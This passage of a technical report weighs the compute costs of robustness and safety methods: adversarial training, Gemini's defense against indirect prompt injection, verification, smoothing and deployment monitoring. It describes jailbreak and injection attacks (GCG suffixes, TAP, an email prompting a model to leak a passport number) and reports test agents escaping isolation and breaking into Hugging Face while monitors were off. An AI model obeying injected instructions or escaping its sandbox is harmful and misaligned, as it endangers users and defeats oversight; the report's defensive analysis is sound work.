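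*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still lists Bartoldson's model first on CIFAR-10. Even testing such models takes a lot of compute, so the study attacked only a quarter of the CIFAR test images and used 40 steps per attack instead of 100, which together cut the work by a factor of ten. Using fewer steps can weaken an attack and make a model look more robust than it is.

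### Lost accuracy on ordinary images

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same design. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8 per pixel, the robust versions' accuracy on clean images was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower. Matching the designs matters because a robust model from 2026 may well beat an ordinary model from 2016. Similarly, the high clean accuracy of Wang's model doesn't rule out a loss from robust training, since ordinary training on the same billion images might have produced even higher accuracy.

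This loss recurs on every request, unlike the cost of training. For a service that classifies two million images a day, it means roughly 96,000 to 156,000 extra mistakes daily. Suppose robustness lowers accuracy on clean images by 6 points and raises accuracy on attacked ones from 0 to 70 percent. If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust model is better only when more than about 8 percent of images are attacks. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even point falls to about one image in 1,200. A filter for banned images could easily face attacks that often, while an app that sorts holiday photos probably wouldn't.

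### Changing words or changing vectors

For a language model, even the version of adversarial training that multiplies compute by 7.7 takes too much compute to use throughout training. It would raise the hypothetical chatbot's training compute from the equivalent of about 123 years of serving its traffic to about 940 years. Developers therefore use adversarial training only in a short fine-tuning stage.

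Text also makes the attack harder. An attack on an image can change a pixel slightly, but an attack on text has to replace whole tokens. The gradient is only a rough guide to which swaps will work, so the program has to try many and run the model on each. *MixAT* (2025) describes the best-known attack of this kind, GCG, which adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and keeps revising it to make a harmful answer more likely. With 20 added tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, there are 2.56 million possible single-token swaps in each round.

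In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) avoid this search by altering the vectors that represent the tokens. These vectors can change by any amount, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. The researchers describe this approach as orders of magnitude more efficient than the search. Their method, CAT, trains the model to resist these attacks on harmful requests and also trains it on ordinary data to keep it useful. A variant, CAPO, doesn't need the ordinary data.

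Latent adversarial training alters the model's internal activations instead of its inputs. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a targeted version in which each training example has a prompt, a harmless answer and a harmful one. The attack pushes the activations towards the harmful answer, and training teaches the model to give the harmless answer anyway. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning, or penalising changes in the model's answers to harmless prompts, reduces side effects.

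The table shows the estimated compute for fine-tuning the hypothetical model on 100 million tokens, assuming the token search runs for 500 rounds and tries 500 swaps in each. The attack on activations starts at layer 40 of 80, so each of its steps runs through only half the model.

| Attack during fine-tuning | Forward passes per example | Equivalent in service traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.3 days |
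| Activations, ten steps | 13.5 | 1.4 days |
| Token vectors, ten steps | 23 | 2.3 days |
| Token search | about 251,000 | nearly 70 years |

A real attacker has to type words, and most altered vectors don't correspond to any. But Xhonneux and colleagues found that robustness to the altered vectors can carry over to attacks made of real tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a partial explanation. It derives a bound on the error under token attacks for a simplified type of transformer, and the bound falls as the changes allowed in training get larger. This supports the method, but real chatbots are far more complicated than the models in the proof.

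Some token attacks can still be worth including. *MixAT* combines them with attacks on vectors, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT's running time as comparable to CAT's. The same paper cites evidence that the length of added strings a model can resist may grow with the square of the length used in training. If this holds in practice, a developer could train on short strings, which are easier to search for.

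### Bigger models and longer reasoning

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), from FAR.AI, tested several model families on several classification tasks and found that, without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust.

Larger models learned more from each adversarial example, but not enough to make up for their size. For instance, if a model ten times as large needs a fifth as many examples, its training still takes twice as much compute. The study also found that, on a spam-detection task, when the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double to succeed as often as before. This held at every model size, but the defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew, so it might eventually reverse for very large models. That is a long extrapolation from a narrow task, and I wouldn't rely on it when planning a product.

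A developer can also use the extra compute when the model answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, without adversarial training for the tasks. Important exceptions included settings where more reasoning didn't help and new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

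In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) got similar gains from smaller open models, but only when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When it was visible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. If a model is supposed to keep a password secret, for example, each extra reasoning token is another chance to reveal it. If that chance were 1 in 10,000 per token, 100 tokens would leak the password about 1 percent of the time and 10,000 tokens about 63 percent. A company that shows users the model's reasoning therefore can't assume that longer reasoning is safer.

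Reasoning also seems to help most when the model is already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) attributes this to how closely the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data, and suggests light fine-tuning on attacked data so that reasoning helps more. On this account, reasoning makes adversarial training more valuable rather than replacing it.

Adversarial training also adds no compute or delay to each request, whereas reasoning adds both. On the hypothetical service, 1,000 reasoning tokens would triple the compute for an average request of 500 tokens. They would also increase the number of sequential steps from 101 to 1,101, so the user would wait about eleven times as long.

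### Hardening Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used adversarial training on a commercial model. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else. A user might ask Gemini to summarise an email that contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger. Gemini can call tools that send email, so it may comply.

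The team first built automated attacks. In TAP, a language model writes and revises the hidden instruction, keeping the versions that bring Gemini closest to the forbidden action. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes instructions and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that make the attack more likely to succeed. Finding a highly successful instruction against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences cost less than $10.

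Running these searches at every training step would have taken a lot of compute, so the team prepared the attacks in advance. It had a language model turn a few successful instructions into thousands of variations for different situations. To get safe answers to train on, the team added a warning to the prompt against revealing private information, and kept the answers in which the model ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. The team then trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples, with additional reinforcement learning. The drawback is that attacks prepared this way target an older model, whereas PGD finds new ones as the weights change.

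The table shows how often the best instruction from each attack obtained the passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
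| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell by about 47 percent on average, but their table shows that this means percentage points, from 89 to 42 percent. Training nearly eliminated successful attacks that rely on random tokens, but it did much less against fluent instructions and almost nothing against TAP on the unfamiliar tool. The two versions of Gemini also differ in other ways, so adversarial training may not account for the whole change. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability hurt its robustness, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's better.

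On 1,799 prompts with attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92 to 18 percent. This result makes the defence look much stronger than it is, because the attacks were not adapted to it. Defences that developers test only on fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt to them.

Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored as well as other leading models on a public chat leaderboard. These results are encouraging, but a small loss could go unnoticed without a comparison to an otherwise identical model that skipped the adversarial training. Gemini may differ from image classifiers in this respect because adversarial examples were only part of its fine-tuning data, while a robust classifier usually trains on altered versions of all its images.

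The warning in the prompt was a stronger defence than the training, at least against TAP on the calendar tool. Gemini 2.0 with the warning leaked the passport number in 10.8 percent of cases, while the hardened Gemini 2.5 without it did so in 94.6 percent. Adding the warning to the hardened model reduced the rate to 6.2 percent. A 50-token warning would add about 10 percent to the compute for an average request on the hypothetical service, and it could also stop the model from sharing private information when the user wants it to.

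The developers said they aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive, since worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings. By that measure, the training didn't help against TAP on the calendar tool, where finding the best instruction took 2,160 queries to Gemini 2.5, half as many as for Gemini 2.0.

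## Proving that a model is robust

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model is robust. AutoAttack runs four attacks, and a classifier that scores well against them may still fail against a fifth. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's prediction on a given input, whatever method the attacker uses.

Testing can't prove that a model is robust because it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible changes to an input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker may change each one by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, the image has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions. A certificate proves that the model is robust to all of them.

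Each certificate applies to only one input and one kind of change, so a proof about small changes in brightness doesn't cover rotating the picture. A certificate also shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which they can prove the label won't change.

### Exact verification

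A ReLU neuron outputs either its input or zero. For any fixed combination of neurons that output zero, the network is a linear function, and standard software can find its worst input. But there are too many combinations to check one by one. The ACAS Xu networks, which tell aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, have only 300 neurons each, but that allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰).

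In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) built a solver that could verify ReLU networks about ten times larger than earlier techniques could handle. They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by turning 3-SAT problems into questions about these networks. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". No known method avoids exponential time on every such list, so there is little reason to expect a verifier that is fast on every ReLU network.

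The translation needs only a few neurons. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, one neuron can compute

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

which is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so for each variable x the network computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The clauses have a solution if and only if some input makes all these terms zero.

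NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual problems are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 test networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables.

### Bounding two neurons

Practical verifiers avoid checking most combinations by calculating bounds on the network's output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example in which the simplest bounds are too wide. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range from −1 to 1. Two neurons compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is z = y₁ + y₂.

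Interval bound propagation tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Since y₁ and y₂ both range from −2 to 2, it gives z a range of −4 to 4. But z equals 2x₁, so its true range is −2 to 2. The computed range is too wide because the intervals don't capture that y₁ can reach 2 only if x₂ is 1, while y₂ can reach 2 only if x₂ is −1. The method takes only about as much compute as two forward passes, but its bounds get looser with each layer.

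CROWN, a more precise method, expresses each bound as a linear function of the original inputs, so shared inputs can cancel. A ReLU isn't linear, so CROWN encloses it between two lines. If the neuron's input y ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Suppose that the two neurons in the example apply ReLU, so that z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂), which truly ranges from 0 to 2. The upper line for each neuron is y/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives z ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, whereas intervals give 4. For the lower bound, setting α to 1 for both neurons gives −2 and setting it to 0 gives the exact answer, 0. The version called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to get the tightest bound.

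Suppose now that the system is safe if z stays below 2.5. The bound of 3 is too loose to prove this, so the verifier turns to branch-and-bound, which splits the problem according to whether a neuron's input is negative:

| Branch | Output in this branch | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ < 0 | ReLU(y₂) | 2 |
| y₁ ≥ 0 | y₁ + ReLU(y₂) | 3, so split again |
| y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ < 0 | y₁ | 2 |
| y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0 | y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ | 2 |

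Every final branch stays at or below 2, which completes the proof.

The bounds for a branch should cover only inputs that meet its conditions, but CROWN's bounds cover all inputs. Earlier verifiers enforced the conditions by solving a linear program for each branch, which is slow. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) instead adds a multiple of each condition to the bound. In a branch where y₁ ≥ 0, for example, it adds βy₁ to the upper bound, with β ≥ 0. This term is never negative inside the branch, so the bound remains valid there, while a positive β lowers the bound at inputs outside the branch. The calculation uses only matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process thousands of branches at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these techniques.

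A verifier that skips the branching is incomplete. It may return "unknown", but it certifies a false claim only if it has a bug. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), state-of-the-art verifiers are usually incomplete on large networks.

Even without branching, CROWN must compute a range for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines, and each range requires a separate backward pass through the earlier layers. Bounding the hypothetical chatbot's 917 million neuron components for a single 400-token prompt would take months of the service's computing, even if the model contained nothing more complicated than ReLUs.

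Memory often runs out first. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 26.8 GB to bound a network with one large hidden layer for 2,048 inputs. Tensor parallelism over two GPUs halved the memory needed, but their implementation falls back on intervals for some neurons. On a six-layer network, that shifted the bounds by up to 792, which would make them useless for most purposes. Splitting only the stored weights and reassembling each layer just before use gave identical bounds and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. But during branch-and-bound, the α values take up more memory than the weights, so splitting the weights doesn't remove the main bottleneck.

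### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives each verifier a network, a property to check and a time limit. A case counts as solved if the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample. Most teams in 2026 chose a machine with a 24 GB GPU. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 percent.

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
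|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 2 minutes | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes | 100% |

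The headline figure depends heavily on the tiny safeNLP networks, which supplied almost a third of the cases. The perfect score on VGG16, the largest network, is less impressive than it looks because it covers only 18 cases, some of which changed only one pixel. On the other hand, the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tests exclude images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify, so the solved share of all images would be higher.

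The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92 percent. Its developers wrote it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, so building a strong verifier no longer takes years of specialised programming.

Verifiers are improving faster than the test networks are growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 main benchmarks, compared with 24 in 2026, but VGG16 has been in the competition since 2022. The hypothetical 70-billion-parameter chatbot is about 500 times as large as VGG16. The vision transformers are a more relevant comparison, since chatbots are transformers too. The chatbot has about a million times as many parameters as these vision transformers, which have two or three layers.

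The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's result is hard to interpret because the designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the benchmark might not expose a tool that claims false proofs. ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect or unsupported results on other benchmarks. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties. A company that relies on a certificate therefore also relies on the verifier's code. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require proofs that a separate program can check.

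Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the served model rounds every result, so a certificate that holds by a very small margin may not apply to that model. The verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

Training a network to be easy to verify also lowers its accuracy. The best such network in the competition had a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, and it labelled only 57.2 percent of ordinary images correctly. Running the verifier for longer would barely raise the certified accuracy, since only 1.3 percent of the images were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. The best adversarially trained model from the previous section scored 73.71 percent under attack at the same limit, but that accuracy is not proven.

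### Voting on noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works on networks of any size because it uses only their predictions. Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy, and return the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every number of the image. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. The result of the vote is then certain to stay the same for any change shorter than

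R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the top label from a single rival. If the image lies at distance R from that boundary, a share Φ(R/σ) of its noisy copies fall on the correct side. Moving the image a distance r towards the boundary reduces the share to Φ((R − r)/σ). When r equals R, the share is one half and the two labels tie. The formula is one-sided because it uses only the top label's probability and assumes all other votes go to one rival.

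The program has to estimate p by sampling, and this limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the true probability might be slightly below 1. If the method may be wrong with probability 0.001, the best available bound is p = 0.001^(1/n). For σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
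| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Going from 1,000 to 100,000 copies takes a hundred times the compute but increases the largest radius by a factor of about 1.5. More copies help even less when the vote is divided. If the true probability is 0.8, the radius cannot exceed 0.42, however many copies are used.

These radii are small. An ImageNet classifier typically takes 150,528 numbers as input, each between 0 and 1. A change of length 1.9 spread evenly over all of them moves each by about 1.25 brightness levels, while the ImageNet attacks in the previous section could move each by up to 4. The same radius still covers changing one pixel from black to white.

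Doubling σ would double the radius for the same p, but noise with σ = 0.5 already has a standard deviation of about 128 brightness levels out of 255. Ordinary classifiers perform badly on such images. Denoised smoothing, a method from 2020, trains a separate network to remove the noise from each copy before classification. On ImageNet, it certified 33 percent of images at a radius of 0.5, with 60 percent accuracy on ordinary images. At a radius of 1.5, it certified 6 percent, and accuracy on ordinary images fell to 38 percent.

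*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) replaced the specially trained cleaner with an existing diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needed further training. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose to 71 percent, the highest of any method at the time. Without noise or voting, the same classifier labels 88.6 percent of ordinary images correctly.

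Each certificate took 10,000 samples, and each sample went through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. On hardware that could process 1,000 samples a second, certifying one image would take 10 seconds. Certifying two million images a day would take 20 billion passes a day through each network. If each certificate could be wrong with probability 0.001, up to about 2,000 of the two million certificates might be false.

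The company can't avoid this by certifying the model once before release, because a certificate describes the vote around one image, not the underlying classifier. Every user's image needs its own vote. The service could use fewer copies and accept smaller radii, but even 100 copies would take at least 100 times the compute per image.

### Certificates for prompts

A company could verify just a small classifier that reads a large model's output. The safeNLP networks are classifiers of this kind, for sentences such as a user's question about whether they are talking to a human. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to represent them as vectors of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those vectors. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checked whether the classifier gave the right label everywhere in the box. It proved this in 418 of 1,080 cases and found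 a point with the wrong label in the other 662. Such a point may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

A linear probe doesn't need a verifier to bound how much its score changes when its input activation changes. If the activation moves by a distance r, the score changes by at most r times the length of the probe's weight vector. But attackers change the chatbot's input text, so a guarantee against them also requires a bound on how far new text can move the activation, which means analyzing the chatbot itself.

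Such bounds weaken quickly with depth. *BlockCert* (2025) gives a formula for how errors build up when approximate copies replace a transformer's blocks. If each block can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.5, an error in the first block can grow about 5,000-fold by the end of a 22-block model and 8 × 10¹³-fold by the end of an 80-block model. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama, the paper assumes the limit on stretching and does not claim a guarantee that holds for every input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tracks more detailed shapes than boxes through transformers up to the size of GPT-2, which is several hundred times smaller than the hypothetical chatbot.

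Other methods don't look inside the chatbot. Erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), protects a safety filter against added tokens. It deletes each set of tokens that the attack could have added, runs the filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. Suppose the filter recognises a plain request for bomb-making instructions, and an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to that request. One of the shortened versions is the original request, which the filter flags, so the prompt is certain to be rejected.

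The number of filter passes depends on where the attacker may add the tokens. For a received prompt of 400 tokens with up to 20 added ones, the counts are:

| Where the added tokens may be | Filter passes |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 7,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 3 × 10³³ |

With the 0.8-billion-parameter HaloGuard as the filter, checking for tokens at the end would add about 19 percent to the compute needed to serve a request. Checking for a block anywhere would take about 70 times as much compute as the request. A filter that scores each token as it processes the prompt could do the end check with far less compute, because every shortened version is the beginning of the full prompt and one pass would produce all 21 verdicts.

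More checks also mean more false alarms, because one mistaken flag is enough to reject the prompt. In the paper, accuracy on safe prompts falls as the limit on erased tokens rises, especially with Llama 2 as the filter. If each version independently had a 0.4 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, 21 checks would reject about 8 percent of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because the versions are similar.

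Users want a chatbot that won't help anyone build a weapon, but this guarantee is much narrower. It covers strings of random tokens like those GCG produces, if they are short enough, but not rephrasing, translation, role-play or a request spread over several messages. It also gives no protection if the filter misses the plain version of the request. The attacks that worked best on the hardened Gemini were fluent instructions, which can differ from a plain request in nearly every word.

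Smoothing is another option, but Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives the probability that the vote defeats an attack from the chance that one altered copy does. If that chance is 80 percent, at least half of ten copies will defeat the attack 99.4 percent of the time. If it is 40 percent, that happens only 37 percent of the time, so the vote does worse than a single copy. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times the compute of generating one.

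The certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually instead of dropping to zero. It proposes a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with high probability, and fits the bound to data from known attacks. The resulting guarantee is more realistic but may not hold for a new kind of attack. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general and a method that works on closed models.

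*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead removes random parts of the user's message from each copy and leaves the system prompt intact. A changed token can affect only the copies that keep it. Suppose an attacker changes 10 of 400 tokens and each copy keeps 20 chosen at random. About 40 percent of the copies then contain a changed token, so the attacker can't change the verdict if more than about 90 percent of copies originally agreed. But the harmful request has to be recognizable from the 20 scattered tokens in each copy. Keeping 100 tokens would make each copy easier to judge, but about 94 percent of copies would then contain a changed token and the guarantee would no longer hold.

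A company can also try to bound how often its chatbot gives an unsafe answer when nobody is attacking it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops bounds for such rare events. With plain sampling, the company would need about 6.9 million answers, none of them unsafe, to show with 99.9 percent confidence that fewer than one answer in a million is unsafe. That is about three and a half days of the hypothetical service's traffic, and every answer would have to be judged. The bound would apply only to prompts like those sampled, not to an attacker's.

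## Choosing what runs on every request, on a sample, or before release

A company can run a method on every request, on a sample of requests after the model has answered them, or on the model before release. That choice often determines whether the method is practical, because methods differ widely in how much compute they need. A probe adds about a ten-millionth of a forward pass per token, while an attribution graph takes about 4,000 forward passes for one prompt.

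A check on every request covers all traffic and can stop an answer, but it has to be fast and use little compute per token. A check on a sample can take minutes and thousands of forward passes, but it misses whatever falls outside the sample and usually finds a problem after the user has received the answer. A check before release can take weeks, and its compute doesn't grow with traffic, but its results become outdated as users, attackers and the model change.

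### A method that takes 100 forward passes

Suppose the hypothetical chatbot company has a method that takes 100 forward passes per request, as integrated gradients does with 50 steps. The company wants to find a problem that occurs in ten of its two million daily requests, and the method always recognises it. If the company checks a random share r of the traffic, the chance of catching at least one case in a day is 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰.

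| Share of traffic checked | Requests checked per day | Overhead | Chance of a catch in one day | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 million | 10,000% | 100% | 1 day |
| 1% | 20,000 | 100% | 9.6% | 30 days |
| 0.01% | 200 | 1% | 0.1% | about 8 years |

Checking 1 percent of traffic doubles the company's computing use and still misses all ten cases on nine days out of ten. Small random samples work much better for common problems. If 1 percent of requests had the problem, a daily sample of 200 requests would include at least one case on 87 percent of days.

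Choosing the sample deliberately rather than at random helps find rare problems. If a probe flags 2,000 requests a day, including eight of the ten cases, running the method on the flagged requests finds all eight for an overhead of 10 percent. LASER, a technique from OpenAI, applies the same idea to safety evaluations and combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the most useful data. However, a sample chosen this way contains only the kinds of problem that the selector can detect.

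Delaying some checks also reduces the energy they use. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a model with 1.7 billion parameters on an Nvidia B300 GPU. When the GPU served sixteen users at once instead of one, the energy per generated token fell from 994 to 347 millijoules, but each user waited three times as long for a token. A classifier that writes out its reasoning can run in large batches to save energy if nobody is waiting for its result. Manohararajah and Thangarasa are designing a rival chip and have an interest in showing the GPU's weaknesses, but the trade-off is well known.

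### Early explanations stayed with engineers

In the early years of commercial interpretability, companies mostly used it before release. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who didn't yet use explanations, and the other thirty or so described how their organisations had used them. Feature attribution was the most common technique, usually with Shapley values.

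The main users of the explanations were the engineers who built the models. They used them to check whether a model relied on sensible features and to look for the cause when it performed badly. Engineers used the explanations in five of the eight deployments the study summarises, and specialists such as loan officers and content moderators used them in the other three. None of the deployments served the people the decisions affected.

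One reason was that the explanations often disagreed with expert judgement, partly because the models had learned accidental correlations. Engineers want to find these correlations, but a bank doesn't want to cite one in a letter to a customer. Interviewees also worried that explanations might leak private training data, and many organisations had never decided what an explanation should achieve.

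Speed was another obstacle for one insurer, which wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. Computing influence functions took too long because of the Hessian, and when the insurer let the computation finish, the same few unusual drivers came out as influential for everyone. Another company used heatmaps to see which parts of a driver's face its model relied on. Its engineers could inspect one video with them, but found no useful way to combine the heatmaps from 100 million frames.

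Most of the organisations that described their own use belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanations than the average company. The interviews also predate modern chatbots. Still, the lender Zopa followed a similar pattern in 2021, when it used SageMaker Clarify to give its underwriters explanations.

### Every message at Rakuten

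Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. The detector had to check every message, because any message it skipped could expose someone's data. Rakuten also wanted to avoid training the detector on real customers' personal data.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the detector that the two companies built in 2025. A separate "sidecar" model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message alongside the main model but generates no text. Its layer 12 activations pass through the encoder of an SAE with 32,768 latents. A random forest, a vote among many decision trees, then labels each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none. The team trained the forest on synthetic messages in English and Japanese.

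The detector reached an F1 score of 96 percent, while the same Llama model scored 51 percent when the team prompted it to find the personal data. Larger models did about as well as the detector when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much to run and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much.

On the hypothetical service, an 8-billion-parameter sidecar that read only the prompts would add about 9 percent to the total computation. Splitting the prompts into 128-token chunks that overlap by 32 tokens, as Goodfire did in its tests, would raise this to about 11 percent. But the detector needs only the first 12 of the sidecar's 32 layers, so stopping there would cut the overhead to about 4 percent.

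On real messages, detectors built on SAE latents found more of the personal data than detectors built directly on activations. This surprised Goodfire and was contrary to most earlier comparisons. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons, including the large difference between synthetic and real messages and the Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 8B handles less well. In a separate test on synthetic data, the SAE gave no advantage in English alone, so a company with English-speaking customers may not get the same benefit.

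The team also tried the simpler approach of fine-tuning DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, on the same task. DeBERTa found as many items as the SAE-based detector when the exact boundaries had to match, and more when covering half of an item counted. *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* predicted that critical systems would basically never use SAE features, because anyone who can describe the desired feature already has the data to train something better. Rakuten's deployment counts against the prediction, but the DeBERTa result supports the reasoning behind it.

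Goodfire's best argument for the sidecar is that, once it is running, a company can add a probe for another kind of data with almost no extra overhead and without affecting the existing probes. With a fine-tuned classifier, the company would have to retrain the model or run a second one. So a company that needs a single detector should probably fine-tune a small model, while one that expects to need dozens has a good reason to run a sidecar.

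### Checks that run behind the answer

OpenAI uses its Safety Reasoner, a model that judges content against a written policy, both during and after generation. For images and for videos from its Sora 2 model, it evaluates the output in steps and blocks unsafe results in real time. In some other cases it runs asynchronously, which still uses computation but doesn't delay the answer, and OpenAI can still intervene if the check finds something unsafe. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of computing for these checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns which risks arise in practice.

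A delayed check is riskier when the model is an agent that can run code or send email, because the harm may be done before the check finishes. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (in Spanish), the incident began during evaluations in which OpenAI hadn't switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends), so a better detector wouldn't have helped.

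OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then extended its monitoring with probes that run on every token the model generates and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more compute. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't determine within another 30 minutes whether the alert is a false alarm.

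OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads. Probes use a negligible amount of compute, so nearly all of this must come from the later stages. On the hypothetical service, 20 percent would be enough compute for another 400,000 requests a day. OpenAI made the estimate in August, before it began monitoring customers' use of GPT-6 Astra in this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, says the company now monitors all external Astra traffic that uses tools, "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

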